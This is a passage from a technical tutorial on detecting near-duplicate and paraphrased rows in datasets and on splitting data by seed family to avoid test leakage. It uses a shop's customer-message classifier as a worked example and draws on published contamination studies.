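The shop could have the same problem. If one employee wrote all the seeds and one language model reworded them, a message from an unseen family still has that employee's style and that model's phrasing. A grouped split can show how well the classifier handles new messages of this kind, but real customers may write differently. As with pretraining contamination, comparing a random split with a grouped split would not reveal the problem.

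Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. True Detective, the set of detective puzzles they used as a control for MuSR, did not meet this standard because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before and after training. The flat score is therefore only weak evidence that the model had not become better at solving detective puzzles. In the run with 500 duplicates, Qwen3's score on the same puzzles rose modestly, which suggests that some of what it learned from MuSR carried over.

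## Finding near-duplicates by wording and by meaning

If a paraphrased dataset has no lineage column, its builder has to work out from the texts which rows belong to the same family. Search methods can compare the wording of two rows, their meaning, or both. Language model developers use the same methods to look for test questions in their training data, and most published measurements of how well the methods work come from that use.

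The simplest search looks for identical text, but even that requires a decision about what to compare. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited collections of malicious programs converted into images. The builders of one collection had removed repeated program files, yet 14.9% of its test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Two files can differ in a signing certificate or a version number and still contain the same code, which produces the same image. A builder working with text should likewise compare only what the classifier reads, because an order number or a date stored with each message would make every row look unique. The comparison should also ignore capitals, punctuation and spacing.

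### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The original kettle message, K0, has 18 words and therefore 14 overlapping 5-grams, from "the kettle I ordered on" to "would like my money back". A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams that two rows share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

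The table compares K0 with its four variants and with D0, a message from a different seed: "The kettle I ordered on Monday has not arrived, and I would like to know where it is." D0 has the label "delivery".

| Row compared with K0 | Shared 5-grams | Jaccard similarity, 5-grams | Jaccard similarity, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| K2 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| K3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
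| K4 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| D0 (different seed) | 2 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

K3 and K4 are the same request as K0 but share no 5-gram with it, while D0 is a different request that shares two. Any cut-off low enough to link K3 to K0 would therefore link D0 as well. Comparing single words has the same problem. Even if the search matched "Monday's" with "Monday", "kettle's" with "kettle", "ordered" with "order" and "cracked" with "crack", K3's similarity to K0 would only reach 0.27, still well below D0's.

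Searches of large training corpora usually require much longer matches. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-3's developers counted 13 shared words in a row as contamination, and GPT-4's counted 50 shared characters. Neither rule would link K0 to K1, which look almost identical, because their longest shared run is eight words, or fewer than 40 characters. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large text collections, grades test items by the share of their 50-character stretches that occur in the corpus. An item is clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%. If K0 were in the corpus and K1 in the test set, K1 would score 0% and count as clean.

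Shorter sequences catch more rewordings but also cause more false alarms. Even ten words can be too few for multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that a 10-gram search matched because both offered the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in the same order. One remedy, used in *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a small language model, is to give more weight to rare sequences. In the shop's data, "I would like my money" probably occurs in many unrelated refund requests, so it should count for less than "a cracked lid and I".

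How much of the original wording survives depends partly on which model paraphrases it. *PTEB* (2025), which paraphrases the texts used to test embedding models, compared three language models as paraphrasers. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, also rated how well all the paraphrases kept the meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. The paraphrases by gpt-oss-20b averaged 4.44, with a normalised edit distance of 0.55 from the originals, where 0 means identical text. Gemma's own averaged 4.26, with an edit distance of 0.81, and other models also rated them highly. A search for shared wording would probably find fewer families in a dataset expanded with Gemma than in one expanded with gpt-oss-20b, although Gemma's paraphrases keep the meaning almost as well.

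### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

The shop's expanded file of 5,000 rows contains about 12.5 million pairs, which a computer can compare directly. A file of a million rows contains about 500 billion pairs. MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing avoid comparing most of them.

MinHash replaces each row's n-grams with a short list of numbers, called a signature:

1. Apply a hash function, which turns each n-gram into an effectively random number, to every n-gram in the row. Keep only the smallest number.
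2. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 128 in all. The 128 smallest numbers form the signature.
3. Compare two rows by counting the positions at which their signatures agree. The share that agree estimates the Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because every n-gram found in either row is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two signatures agree at a position only when the n-gram with the smallest number is in both rows, so the probability of agreement is the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of distinct ones. This is the Jaccard similarity, which for K0 and K1 is 6/21, or 0.29.

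Locality-sensitive hashing then uses the signatures to choose which pairs to compare. It cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and puts rows in the same bucket if all $r$ numbers in a band agree. Two rows become a candidate pair if they share a bucket for at least one band. If their Jaccard similarity is $s$, all the numbers in a given band agree with probability $s^r$, so no band matches with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The probability that the search finds the pair is therefore

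$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of 8 hashes, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has

$$1 - (1 - 0.8^8)^{16} = 1 - (1 - 0.168)^{16} \approx 0.95.$$

The probability falls to about 6% at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.3. This steep drop helps when removing lightly edited copies from a large corpus, because unrelated pairs rarely become candidates. It works badly for paraphrases such as K0 and K1, which would become a candidate pair only about once in 1,400 attempts.

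A builder can loosen the search by using more bands with fewer hashes in each. With 64 bands of 2, the signature still has 128 numbers, but K0 and K1 match 99.6% of the time, and K0 and K2 match 76% of the time. Pairs as similar as K0 and D0 also match 32% of the time. K3 and K4 still never match K0, because their Jaccard similarity to K0 is zero, which makes the probability of a match zero under any setting.

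### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

To find K3 and K4, the search has to compare meanings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a whole text. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when treated as vectors:

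$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The search embeds every row once, then looks for each test row's nearest neighbours, the training rows with the highest cosine similarity to it. For a few thousand rows, a computer can calculate every similarity. For many millions, builders often use an approximate index, which is faster but can miss some neighbours.

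The builder must also decide how similar two rows have to be before the search flags them. A threshold that is too high misses paraphrases, and one that is too low flags unrelated rows. Thresholds from other projects are a poor guide because embedding models can give the same pair of rows different similarity scores. In their programming experiments, Yang and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.9 with CodeLlama embeddings but 0.6 with those from a general sentence model. Even with one model, the right threshold depends on the data's subject matter.

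### Why a fixed threshold fails in a narrow subject

Yang and colleagues compared embeddings of different questions from the same subject in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark they had reworded for their training experiments. No single similarity threshold suited both abstract algebra and sociology. Unrelated algebra questions often had quite similar embeddings, so a threshold of 0.4 would produce many false matches. A threshold of 0.8 would solve that problem but make reworded sociology questions hard to find.

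Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched general-purpose training datasets for questions from CyberMetric-500, a benchmark of 500 cybersecurity questions. Neither exact matching nor n-gram overlap found any in two of the datasets, Tülu 3 and Alpaca. Embedding similarity flagged 140 questions (28.0%) in Tülu 3 and 166 (33.2%) in Alpaca, but a language model that checked the matches confirmed only 3 and 11. The researchers describe checking a subset of the matches, so the confirmed counts may be too low, but most of the flagged questions were probably false alarms.

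They suggest two causes. Embedding models have trained on relatively little cybersecurity text, so they may miss fine distinctions within it, and they may mistake shared technical vocabulary for shared content. In response, the researchers raised the threshold to between 0.75 and 0.8 and added the check by a language model.

The shop's messages are just as narrow. Nearly all of them mention an order, an item and a problem, so an embedding search would probably score K0 and D0 as quite similar. It might even score them as more similar than K0 and K4, which uses "water boiler" for the kettle.

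A builder can measure this overlap by comparing similarity scores for two groups of pairs. The first group comes from rewording some seeds again with the original model and instructions, so its pairs certainly belong together. The second consists of unrelated messages that different people wrote independently. If the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold will either miss families or flag unrelated rows, and the builder can see how many of each to expect. Measuring each class separately is useful because refund requests may resemble each other more than messages labelled "something else" do.

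### Asking a language model about each pair

People can usually tell that K0 and D0 ask for different things, and so can a capable language model. But asking about every pair would be expensive. If the shop compares 1,000 test rows with 4,000 training rows, it has four million pairs to check. Yang and colleagues' method, the LLM decontaminator, uses embeddings to choose a few pairs and a language model to judge them:

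1. Embed the training rows and the test items.
2. For each test item, retrieve the *k* training rows with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Give a strong language model, such as GPT-4, each pair with a fixed set of instructions, and have it answer "True" if the training row might be a rewording of the test item and "False" otherwise.
4. Record every pair that receives a "True".

With *k* set to 10, the shop would need 10,000 judgements instead of four million. The method also needs no similarity threshold, because it always takes the *k* closest rows.

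To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 pairs for three MMLU subjects and for HumanEval. In each set, half the pairs matched a test question with its rewording and half were random. They also built sets with questions translated into Chinese for MMLU and into other programming languages for HumanEval. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Version of the question | Algebra | Sociology | US history | HumanEval |
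|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | Reworded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | Reworded | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.938 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | Reworded | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | – |
| LLM decontaminator | Reworded | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| 10-gram overlap | Chinese, or C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | Chinese, or C | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.774 |
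| Embeddings, multilingual model | Chinese, or C | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 | – |
| LLM decontaminator | Chinese, or C | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.974 |

10-gram overlap would do better on ordinary paraphrases than its scores of zero, because Yang and colleagues chose rewordings that it would miss. But it also produced false matches. It scored 0.816 on exact copies of the US history questions, which implies about 45 false matches among the 100 random pairs if it found all 100 copies.

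Plain embedding search did slightly better than the LLM decontaminator on English rewordings in algebra and sociology. The decontaminator was the only method that did well in every column and the only one with no false alarms on MMLU, so its scores imply that it missed between 6 and 11 of every 100 English rewordings. The multilingual model scored 0.111 in US history, which is odd because it scored 0.985 on Chinese translations of those questions. Yang and colleagues do not explain the low score.

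The researchers supplied the pairs, so the test measures how well GPT-4 judged them, but not how often the decontaminator's embedding search would have retrieved the right training row from thousands of others. GPT-4 can't flag a row that the search misses, and a search using an English embedding model could easily miss a Chinese translation.

The mix of pairs also makes every method look better than it would in practice. Half the pairs in the test were real matches, but only about 3,200 of the shop's four million pairs would be, because each of the 1,000 test rows has four relatives, of which 3.2 on average go to training. A method that compared every pair and wrongly flagged only 1% of the unrelated ones would produce about 40,000 false matches. Even if it found every real match, only about one in thirteen flagged pairs would be real. Retrieving candidates first greatly reduces the problem.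 If the ten nearest neighbours of each test row included all 3,200 real matches, only 6,800 unrelated pairs would remain, and a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of them would add 340 false matches.

Yang and colleagues then searched public datasets, in at least some cases with *k* set to 1. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, they found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or 12.8%. They also found rewordings of 79 test questions from the MATH benchmark in its own training set. One test question asks how many three-digit multiples of 11 there are, and the matching training question asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. In its blog post about the work, *Catch me if you can!*, the research group LMSYS reports that rewordings also remained in StarCoder-Data, a collection of code whose builders had already removed files containing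 HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions.

A newer comparison ranks the methods in the same order. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested them on GPT-4 paraphrases of questions from three benchmarks, using 450 items in total. Overlap of 13 words scored an F1 of 0.40, embedding similarity 0.695 and the LLM decontaminator 0.81. Mehta's combination of several methods scored 0.875.

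However, these scores are weak evidence. Mehta does not give the similarity threshold, and embedding search scored lower on exact copies (0.52) than on paraphrases, although exact copies should be the easiest to find. The paper also reports two different scores, 0.49 and 0.55, for the best existing method on texts that are conceptually similar to the benchmark but don't paraphrase it.

The judge's instructions matter because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Yang and colleagues give the example of two school mathematics problems with the same structure but different names and numbers, and leave open whether the pair is contamination. For the shop, the judge should decide whether one message could be a rewording of the other. If it is asked only whether both customers want a refund, it will link almost every row in the "refund" class.

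### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search of this kind. Before their training experiments, they looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. For each question in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they took close matches from each of five training datasets and had a Gemini model judge the pairs. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first had accepted.

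The result depended heavily on how many matches they checked. In CodeForces, 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had at least one among their 100 closest matches (an appendix to the paper gives 77.5%). In MBPP, about 90% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and all of them had one among the closest 100. Searches that check only the closest match, like some of those by Yang and colleagues, could therefore miss many duplicates.

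Checking more matches also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge with human labels on 190 pairs. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs people had labelled exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the benchmark task was only a part or a special case of the training task. It also accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, if errors were independent, checking 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99% of the time.

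The second judge must have removed some of these errors, but the researchers do not report how many remained. The MBPP result holds either way, because a 4.5% error rate cannot explain duplicates among 90% of the closest matches. The 75.9% for CodeForces is less certain. The first judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs that people had labelled unrelated or merely related, but such a small sample cannot rule out an error rate of 1%. At that rate, 63% of problems with 100 unrelated candidates would have at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the corpus, but false matches could make the CodeForces figure too high.

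Cosine similarity also tracked duplication only loosely in this search. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 but reached only 60% to 85% above 0.8, and many duplicates scored below 0.8. *IronLLM*'s developers passed only pairs above 0.8 to a language model and then to people. They used a different embedding model, so the values are not directly comparable, but a cut-off that high could exclude many paraphrases before anyone judges them.

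Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the duplicates through filters that model developers have described in their reports. The table gives the percentage of known duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13 shared words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
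| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, with 13-word overlap | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All filters combined, including two for code on MBPP | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The MinHash filter found one of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs. Most of the pairs are not paraphrases, so these results are weaker evidence about paraphrases than they seem. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the sampled MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but were solved by the same algorithm. Only 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively, were paraphrases in the same language. Olmo 3's developer had already filtered the corpus, which may have removed the easiest matches. Still, 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs were nearly word-for-word copies, more than all the filters together removed.

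Most developers seem to rely on filters that compare wording. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method the reports describe in any detail compares wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing meaning, and it does not explain how.

### Misses, false alarms and cost

| Method | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag by mistake | Cost |
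|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Every rewording | Stock messages that several people wrote independently | Very low |
| N-gram overlap or MinHash | Thorough rewordings, such as K3 and K4 | Rows with the same set phrases or answer options | Low |
| Embeddings with a threshold | Distant rewordings, and translations if the model knows only one language | Different items on the same narrow subject | One run of an embedding model per row |
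| Embeddings, then a judge | Rows that the search does not retrieve, and some that the judge rejects | A few close but unrelated pairs, more of them as *k* grows | One call to a language model per retrieved pair |

Methods that need less compute can still find duplicates that an embedding search misses. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their embedding search on Primus-Reasoning, a dataset whose builders had knowingly used tasks from CTIBench, a set of cybersecurity benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 33.4% of CTIBench's multiple-choice questions and embedding similarity only 13.5%, so the embedding search must have missed more than half of the questions that exact matching found. Weerawardhena and colleagues do not explain the difference. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so the embedding search may have compared longer or differently formatted passages.

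For a dataset of a few thousand short messages, all these methods are affordable, and people's time is likely to be the main cost. For a large dataset, calls to a strong language model can become the main cost. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models on their judge's decisions as a cheaper substitute. On new pairs, the smaller models found 84% of the duplicates in CodeForces and 89% in MBPP, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates. These figures measure agreement with the larger judge, so any mistakes the smaller models learned from it count as correct.

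### A working order

A builder can combine the methods so that each one looks for relatives that the cheaper ones missed:

1. Search for exact matches in the text that the classifier reads, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.
2. Search for shared wording. In a small dataset, calculate the 5-gram overlap for every pair. In a large one, use MinHash with settings loose enough to find known paraphrases.
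3. Embed every row and retrieve its nearest neighbours. The number retrieved should be larger than the largest family the builder expects.
4. Have a language model judge the retrieved pairs, with instructions that define what counts as a rewording.
5. Check a sample of pairs by hand, on both sides of the threshold or of the judge's decision.

The builder should keep the confirmed matches from every step, since a later method may miss what an earlier one found. The number of neighbours retrieved matters most when families are large. In the Reddit corpus of Boulila and colleagues, schizophrenia posts had about 70 rows per family, so a search for ten neighbours could not retrieve a whole family at once. Ten may be enough to show that a test row has a family member in the training set, but rebuilding the families requires retrieving more neighbours or merging overlapping matches into groups.

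Checking pairs by hand above the threshold reveals false alarms, and checking pairs below it reveals misses. Since most low-scoring pairs are unrelated, the sample used to find misses should come mainly from just below the threshold. If 100 random pairs from that range are checked and none are related, the true share of related pairs could still be as high as 3%. In a range of 20,000 pairs, that would be 600 misses.

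Larson and Leach describe two further checks that need no hand-labelling of pairs. One is to vary the threshold and see whether the conclusion changes. In one of their image collections, measured leakage was 38.3% at the strictest setting and 50.6% at the setting they chose, so the test set leaked badly at both settings.

The other check uses the labels. If two matched images had different labels, either the match was false or one of the labels was wrong. Larson and Leach report this check for the seven collections on which they retrained classifiers. In five of them, at most 0.15% of the matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs. The check suits paraphrased datasets especially well because every row inherits its seed's label. A match between a "refund" row and a "delivery" row, such as K0 and D0, must be false unless someone changed a label after copying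 it. But the check cannot detect a false match between two unrelated refund requests, so the share of matches with different labels understates the error rate.

### Why recorded lineage is better

A lineage column identifies every row's relatives without a threshold, a judge or a search. It links K4 to K0 as reliably as it links K1 to K0, even though K4 came from K3 and shares almost no wording with the original. Recording lineage takes almost no effort while the builder is generating the rows. Inferring it later is slow and leaves errors. In the Reddit corpus, for example, a search for shared wording found just under 58% of the linked test rows.

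Lineage also records whether one row came from another, which comparing texts cannot establish. Two customers might independently complain about a cracked kettle lid. Their messages may resemble each other more than K0 resembles K4, but they are separate observations. If customers often make the same complaint, a fair test set should include some messages that resemble training messages. Removing every close match would make the test harder than the classifier's real job.

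If an employee copied one seed from another or entered the same message twice, the recorded lineage will still list the two seeds as independent. A search of the text can catch some of these cases. Patents pose a similar problem because one invention can lead to several related filings, known as a patent family. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) removed overlap between their training, validation and test sets by using the recorded family identifiers and by searching for texts with a cosine similarity above 0.95, calculated from word counts that give rare words more weight. The shop could run the same search on its seeds before paraphrasing them, when the messages still have their original wording and there are only 1,000 to compare instead of 5,000 rows.

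## Splitting by seed family

A grouped split takes eight steps, and it is easiest to start before generating any paraphrases.

### The steps

1. Give each seed an identifier, and copy it to every variant as the language model produces it, including variants of variants.
2. Search the seeds for copies and edited copies of one another, and join those seeds into one group.
3. Assign each whole group at random to the training, validation or test set.
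4. Paraphrase only the training seeds. If the variants already exist, take out those whose seeds are in the validation or test set.
5. Test the model on original items. If the variants are worth testing too, report their scores separately.
6. Check that no group appears in more than one set.
7. Search again for test rows that closely match a training row in wording or meaning.
8. Save each row's assignment before training any model, and keep it fixed.

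### Twelve rows, worked through

Suppose the shop's file has twelve rows from six seeds. Besides the kettle family, it contains two refund requests that employees made by editing earlier ones. T0 is K0 with "kettle" changed to "teapot", and U0 is T0 with "lid" changed to "spout".

| Row | Text | Label | Seed | Group | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K0 | The kettle I ordered on Monday arrived with a cracked lid, and I would like my money back. | refund | K0 | K | training |
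| K1 to K4 | Four rewordings of K0 | refund | K0 | K | training |
| T0 | The teapot I ordered on Monday arrived with a cracked lid, and I would like my money back. | refund | T0 | K | training |
| U0 | The teapot I ordered on Monday arrived with a cracked spout, and I would like my money back. | refund | U0 | K | training |
| L0 | The lamp you sent does not switch on. Please return my payment. | refund | L0 | L | test |
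| D0 | The kettle I ordered on Monday has not arrived, and I would like to know where it is. | delivery | D0 | D | test |
| D1 | Where is my kettle? I ordered it on Monday and it still hasn't come. | delivery | D0 | D | set aside |
| S0 | My sofa was due last week. When will it come? | delivery | S0 | S | training |
| S1 | I am still waiting for the sofa you promised me for last week. Is there a new date? | delivery | S0 | S | training |

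The six seeds make 15 pairs. The Jaccard similarity of their five-word sequences is 0.75 for K0 and T0, 0.47 for T0 and U0, and 0.33 for K0 and U0. No other pair scores above 0.08. With a threshold of 0.4, the search returns two matches, K0 with T0 and T0 with U0.

Union-find is a standard algorithm for turning such pairs into groups. Each seed starts as the representative of its own group. For each match, the algorithm looks up the representatives of the two seeds and, if they differ, points one to the other. The match between K0 and T0 makes K0 the representative of T0. For the match between T0 and U0, the algorithm finds that K0 represents T0, so it points U0 to K0 as well. All three seeds are now in group K, and the variants K1 to K4 join them through their seed identifier. The order of the matches doesn't affect the final groups.

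If the shop had split by seed identifier alone, U0 could have ended up in the test set and T0 in the training set, although the two differ by one word.

Now suppose the shop draws one refund group and one delivery group for testing and gets L and D. It sets D1 aside because D1 is a variant, which leaves two original items in the test set. The nine training rows come from groups K and S, so no group appears in both sets.

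The second search might match D0 with K0, but that would be a false match, so D0 stays. If the search had found another edited copy, the shop would merge the two groups and redraw the split before training.

### Recording and joining seeds

*Small Is Enough* describes software that records each row's lineage as it creates the row. Three language models each reworded 487 paragraphs by one scientist. For each of the 1,461 resulting pairs, the software stored the paragraph identifier, the model that did the rewording and any errors the software had deliberately added. Splitting by paragraph gave 414 for training and 73 for testing. One of the evaluation measures was a classifier that estimated whether the scientist had written a text. It was also trained only on the training paragraphs. Any model used to score the results should follow the same split.

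Joining related seeds matters most when a collection grew without much control. In *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, Weck and Serra (2023) examined SoundDesc, a collection of 32,979 BBC sound recordings with written descriptions. An audio-matching program found 3,601 pairs of recordings that were copies or overlapped. Weck and Serra merged pairs that shared a recording, as union-find does, and divided the resulting groups among sets with similar mixes of sound categories.

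Before making the new split, they measured the harm done by the old one by removing from its training set the 1,388 files that had a duplicate in the validation or test set. The share of descriptions for which the model ranked the right recording first fell from 31.3% to 26.6%. Removing 1,388 files at random lowered that share only to about 30%, so most of the drop came from losing the duplicates rather than from having less data. On the test recordings that had a duplicate, the share fell from 52.2% to 21.6%. Deleting the duplicates would also have fixed the leak, but it would have thrown away training data that grouping kept.

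Weck and Serra also used metadata to find related recordings that the matching program would miss. They grouped nature recordings with the same date, recordist and topic, since clips from one session may share background noise. One model's score was 20.4% on this split and 27.3% on the split that grouped only duplicates. The two test sets contain different recordings, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

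### Originals and variants in the test set

Boulila and colleagues fixed their Reddit split by dividing the original posts first. They assigned 70% of the 149,195 originals to training and 15% each to validation and testing, with a similar mix of classes in each set. They then kept the 79,322 altered copies of training posts and discarded the 33,759 copies of validation and test posts, about 30% of all the copies. The 22,380 test posts are all originals.

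A test set split by seed family can still consist mostly of model-written text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark of 35,000 prompts for prompt injection detectors. It assigns each source prompt and all its descendants to the same set. But every harmless prompt is a GPT-4o-mini paraphrase, reworded up to three times, and GPT-4o-mini also wrote 801 of the 2,070 attacks in the test set. Together, the harmless prompts and these 801 attacks make up about two thirds of the 3,918 test rows.

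Shire and Kim found the generated attacks and templates easier to classify than the rest. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on template-derived rows and 0.983 on the others, so they treat 0.983 as the main result. The other rows still include paraphrased harmless prompts, so the comparison cannot show how much easier paraphrasing makes harmless prompts to classify.

The benchmark has a separate set of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discuss subjects such as security and system instructions. The same detector wrongly flagged 31% of them, compared with 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test. The difference in subject probably explains much of that gap, and its effect cannot be separated from that of rewording in these results. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their grouped split leaves the generator's style in both the training and test sets. They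 treat the share detected as an upper bound for the two types of attack that GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote.

Some test sets need to include variants of the same prompt. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) asked whether safety filters for image generators treat a request differently when it is written in a dialect of English. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects. To retrain one of the filters, they split the original prompts nine to one and kept each with its five dialect versions. The test set had to include these versions so that each dialect could be scored separately, and the grouping ensured that the filter had not trained on the same request in another dialect.

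Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also test variants by design in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. Their benchmark checks whether a language model acting as a tutor keeps correcting a student who pushes back. It has 360 "trap families", each built on one misconception. Three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure give nine dialogues per family, or 3,240 in all. They split the families into a development set of 108 and a test set of 252.

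The researchers did not train the tutors, but they used the development set to refine the scoring rules. A random split would have let them adjust those rules on other versions of the test dialogues. The grouped split keeps the test misconceptions out of the development set, but the wording of the student's pressure can still overlap because both sets draw the student's lines from the same fixed lists of templates.

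### Checking and freezing the split

After splitting by seed family, Boulila and colleagues searched for matches that the grouping had missed. The wording search that had flagged 29.1% of test rows under the random split now flagged 83 posts, or 0.37%. Most of these were reposts or texts written from a template. A search by meaning, with a cosine threshold of 0.90, flagged 174 posts (0.78%), including 80 that the wording search had already found.

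The second figure depends only slightly on the threshold. For 99% of test posts, the closest original training post had a similarity of 0.87 or less, so lowering the threshold to 0.87 would have flagged only about 1% of them. A distant rewording could score below 0.87, but the test posts are originals, so few of them should be rewordings of anything.

A dataset builder can handle the remaining matches by merging their groups and splitting again, or by reporting the score with and without them. Boulila and colleagues reported both scores, which barely differed.

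Once the checks are done, the builder should save a list of each row's identifier and the set it belongs to. Saving only the splitting program's random seed is riskier, because the same seed can produce a different split if the software is updated or the file is reordered. Shire and Kim publish a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They also report overlaps between their test sets. Two of the sets test the detectors in new ways but are not fresh samples, because they reuse 2,693 rows of text from the main test set.

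A stored checksum helps only if someone compares it with the data in use. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting loan defaults from 19 public datasets, automates this comparison. Its software downloads each dataset from its source, rebuilds the table, and checks the column names, the number of rows and loan defaults, and the checksums of the raw file and of the labels in their stored order. If anything differs, the program stops with an error by default, so nobody can accidentally report a score on altered data.

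### Grouped cross-validation

With few seeds, a single test set may be too small. Cross-validation uses every seed for testing once, but it must also keep each seed family together. In the Python library scikit-learn, GroupKFold assigns whole groups to folds. StratifiedGroupKFold also tries to give each fold a similar mix of classes, but Baygin and colleagues stress that it never splits a group to do so. Leave-one-group-out makes each group its own fold, so 1,000 groups require training 1,000 models, compared with five in five-fold cross-validation.

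The twelve rows show why the balance can only be approximate. To have both classes in each of two folds, the shop must pair group K with one delivery group and group L with the other. One fold then has seven refund rows and two delivery rows, and the other has one refund row and two delivery rows. No other arrangement balances the classes better, because group K holds seven of the eight refund rows.

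The shop can paraphrase every seed once and reuse the variants. In each round, it trains on all the rows in the training folds and scores the model only on the originals in the remaining fold. Reusing the variants is safe as long as each one depends on a single seed. If the builder has fine-tuned the paraphrasing model on the whole file, or shows it several customers' messages as examples with each request, a variant of a training seed may contain phrases from a test seed, and the lineage column would not show this.

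Liashkov and colleagues address the equivalent problem in loan tables, where a generator learns from many rows at once and then produces new ones. They refit the generator within each fold, so that it never learns from the held-out rows, and check whether any generated row reproduces a held-out one. For the shop, this means using only the training seeds to choose example messages or fine-tune the paraphraser.

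### Why tuning needs grouping too

Suppose the shop uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and wants to decide how many neighbours should vote on each label. On a random validation set, using one neighbour will probably score best, because the closest training row is usually another wording of the same message. For a message from a new seed, the closest row may be unrelated, and a vote among ten could be more reliable. The shop would therefore choose a setting suited to recognising reworded training messages rather than labelling new ones.

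The mistake would not inflate the final classifier's score on a grouped test set, but it would leave the shop with a less accurate classifier, because the validation data led the shop to choose a worse setting. The same applies to choosing between models and deciding when to stop training.

Nested cross-validation separates tuning from testing, and with related rows it needs groups at both levels:

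1. Divide the groups into outer folds and hold one out.
2. Divide the remaining groups into inner folds, and compare the settings on those.
3. Retrain with the best setting on all the remaining groups, and score the model once on the held-out fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold.

With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ settings, the number of training runs is

$$K_o (K_i m + 1).$$

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings requires 505 runs. That is quick for a classifier based on word counts but slow for a fine-tuned language model. A single grouped split into training, validation and test sets is more practical for the language model. Baygin and colleagues add that nesting helps little if the builder fixed every setting in advance, or has a large test set and uses it only once.

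Data used for tuning can be split by row when each row comes from a different family. Boulila and colleagues, for example, divided their validation set into five folds to choose and calibrate a combination of models. The set contained only original posts, so splitting it by row also split it by family, apart from the occasional repost.

Grouping the validation set does not guarantee a stable choice of settings. Shire and Kim set each detector's threshold, the score above which it reports an attack, by maximising F1 on a grouped validation set. Over five training runs of their best detector, the threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 because F1 hardly changed across that range. When many settings do equally well in validation, the choice among them is partly arbitrary, but it may greatly affect results on other data.

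### Too few seeds in a class

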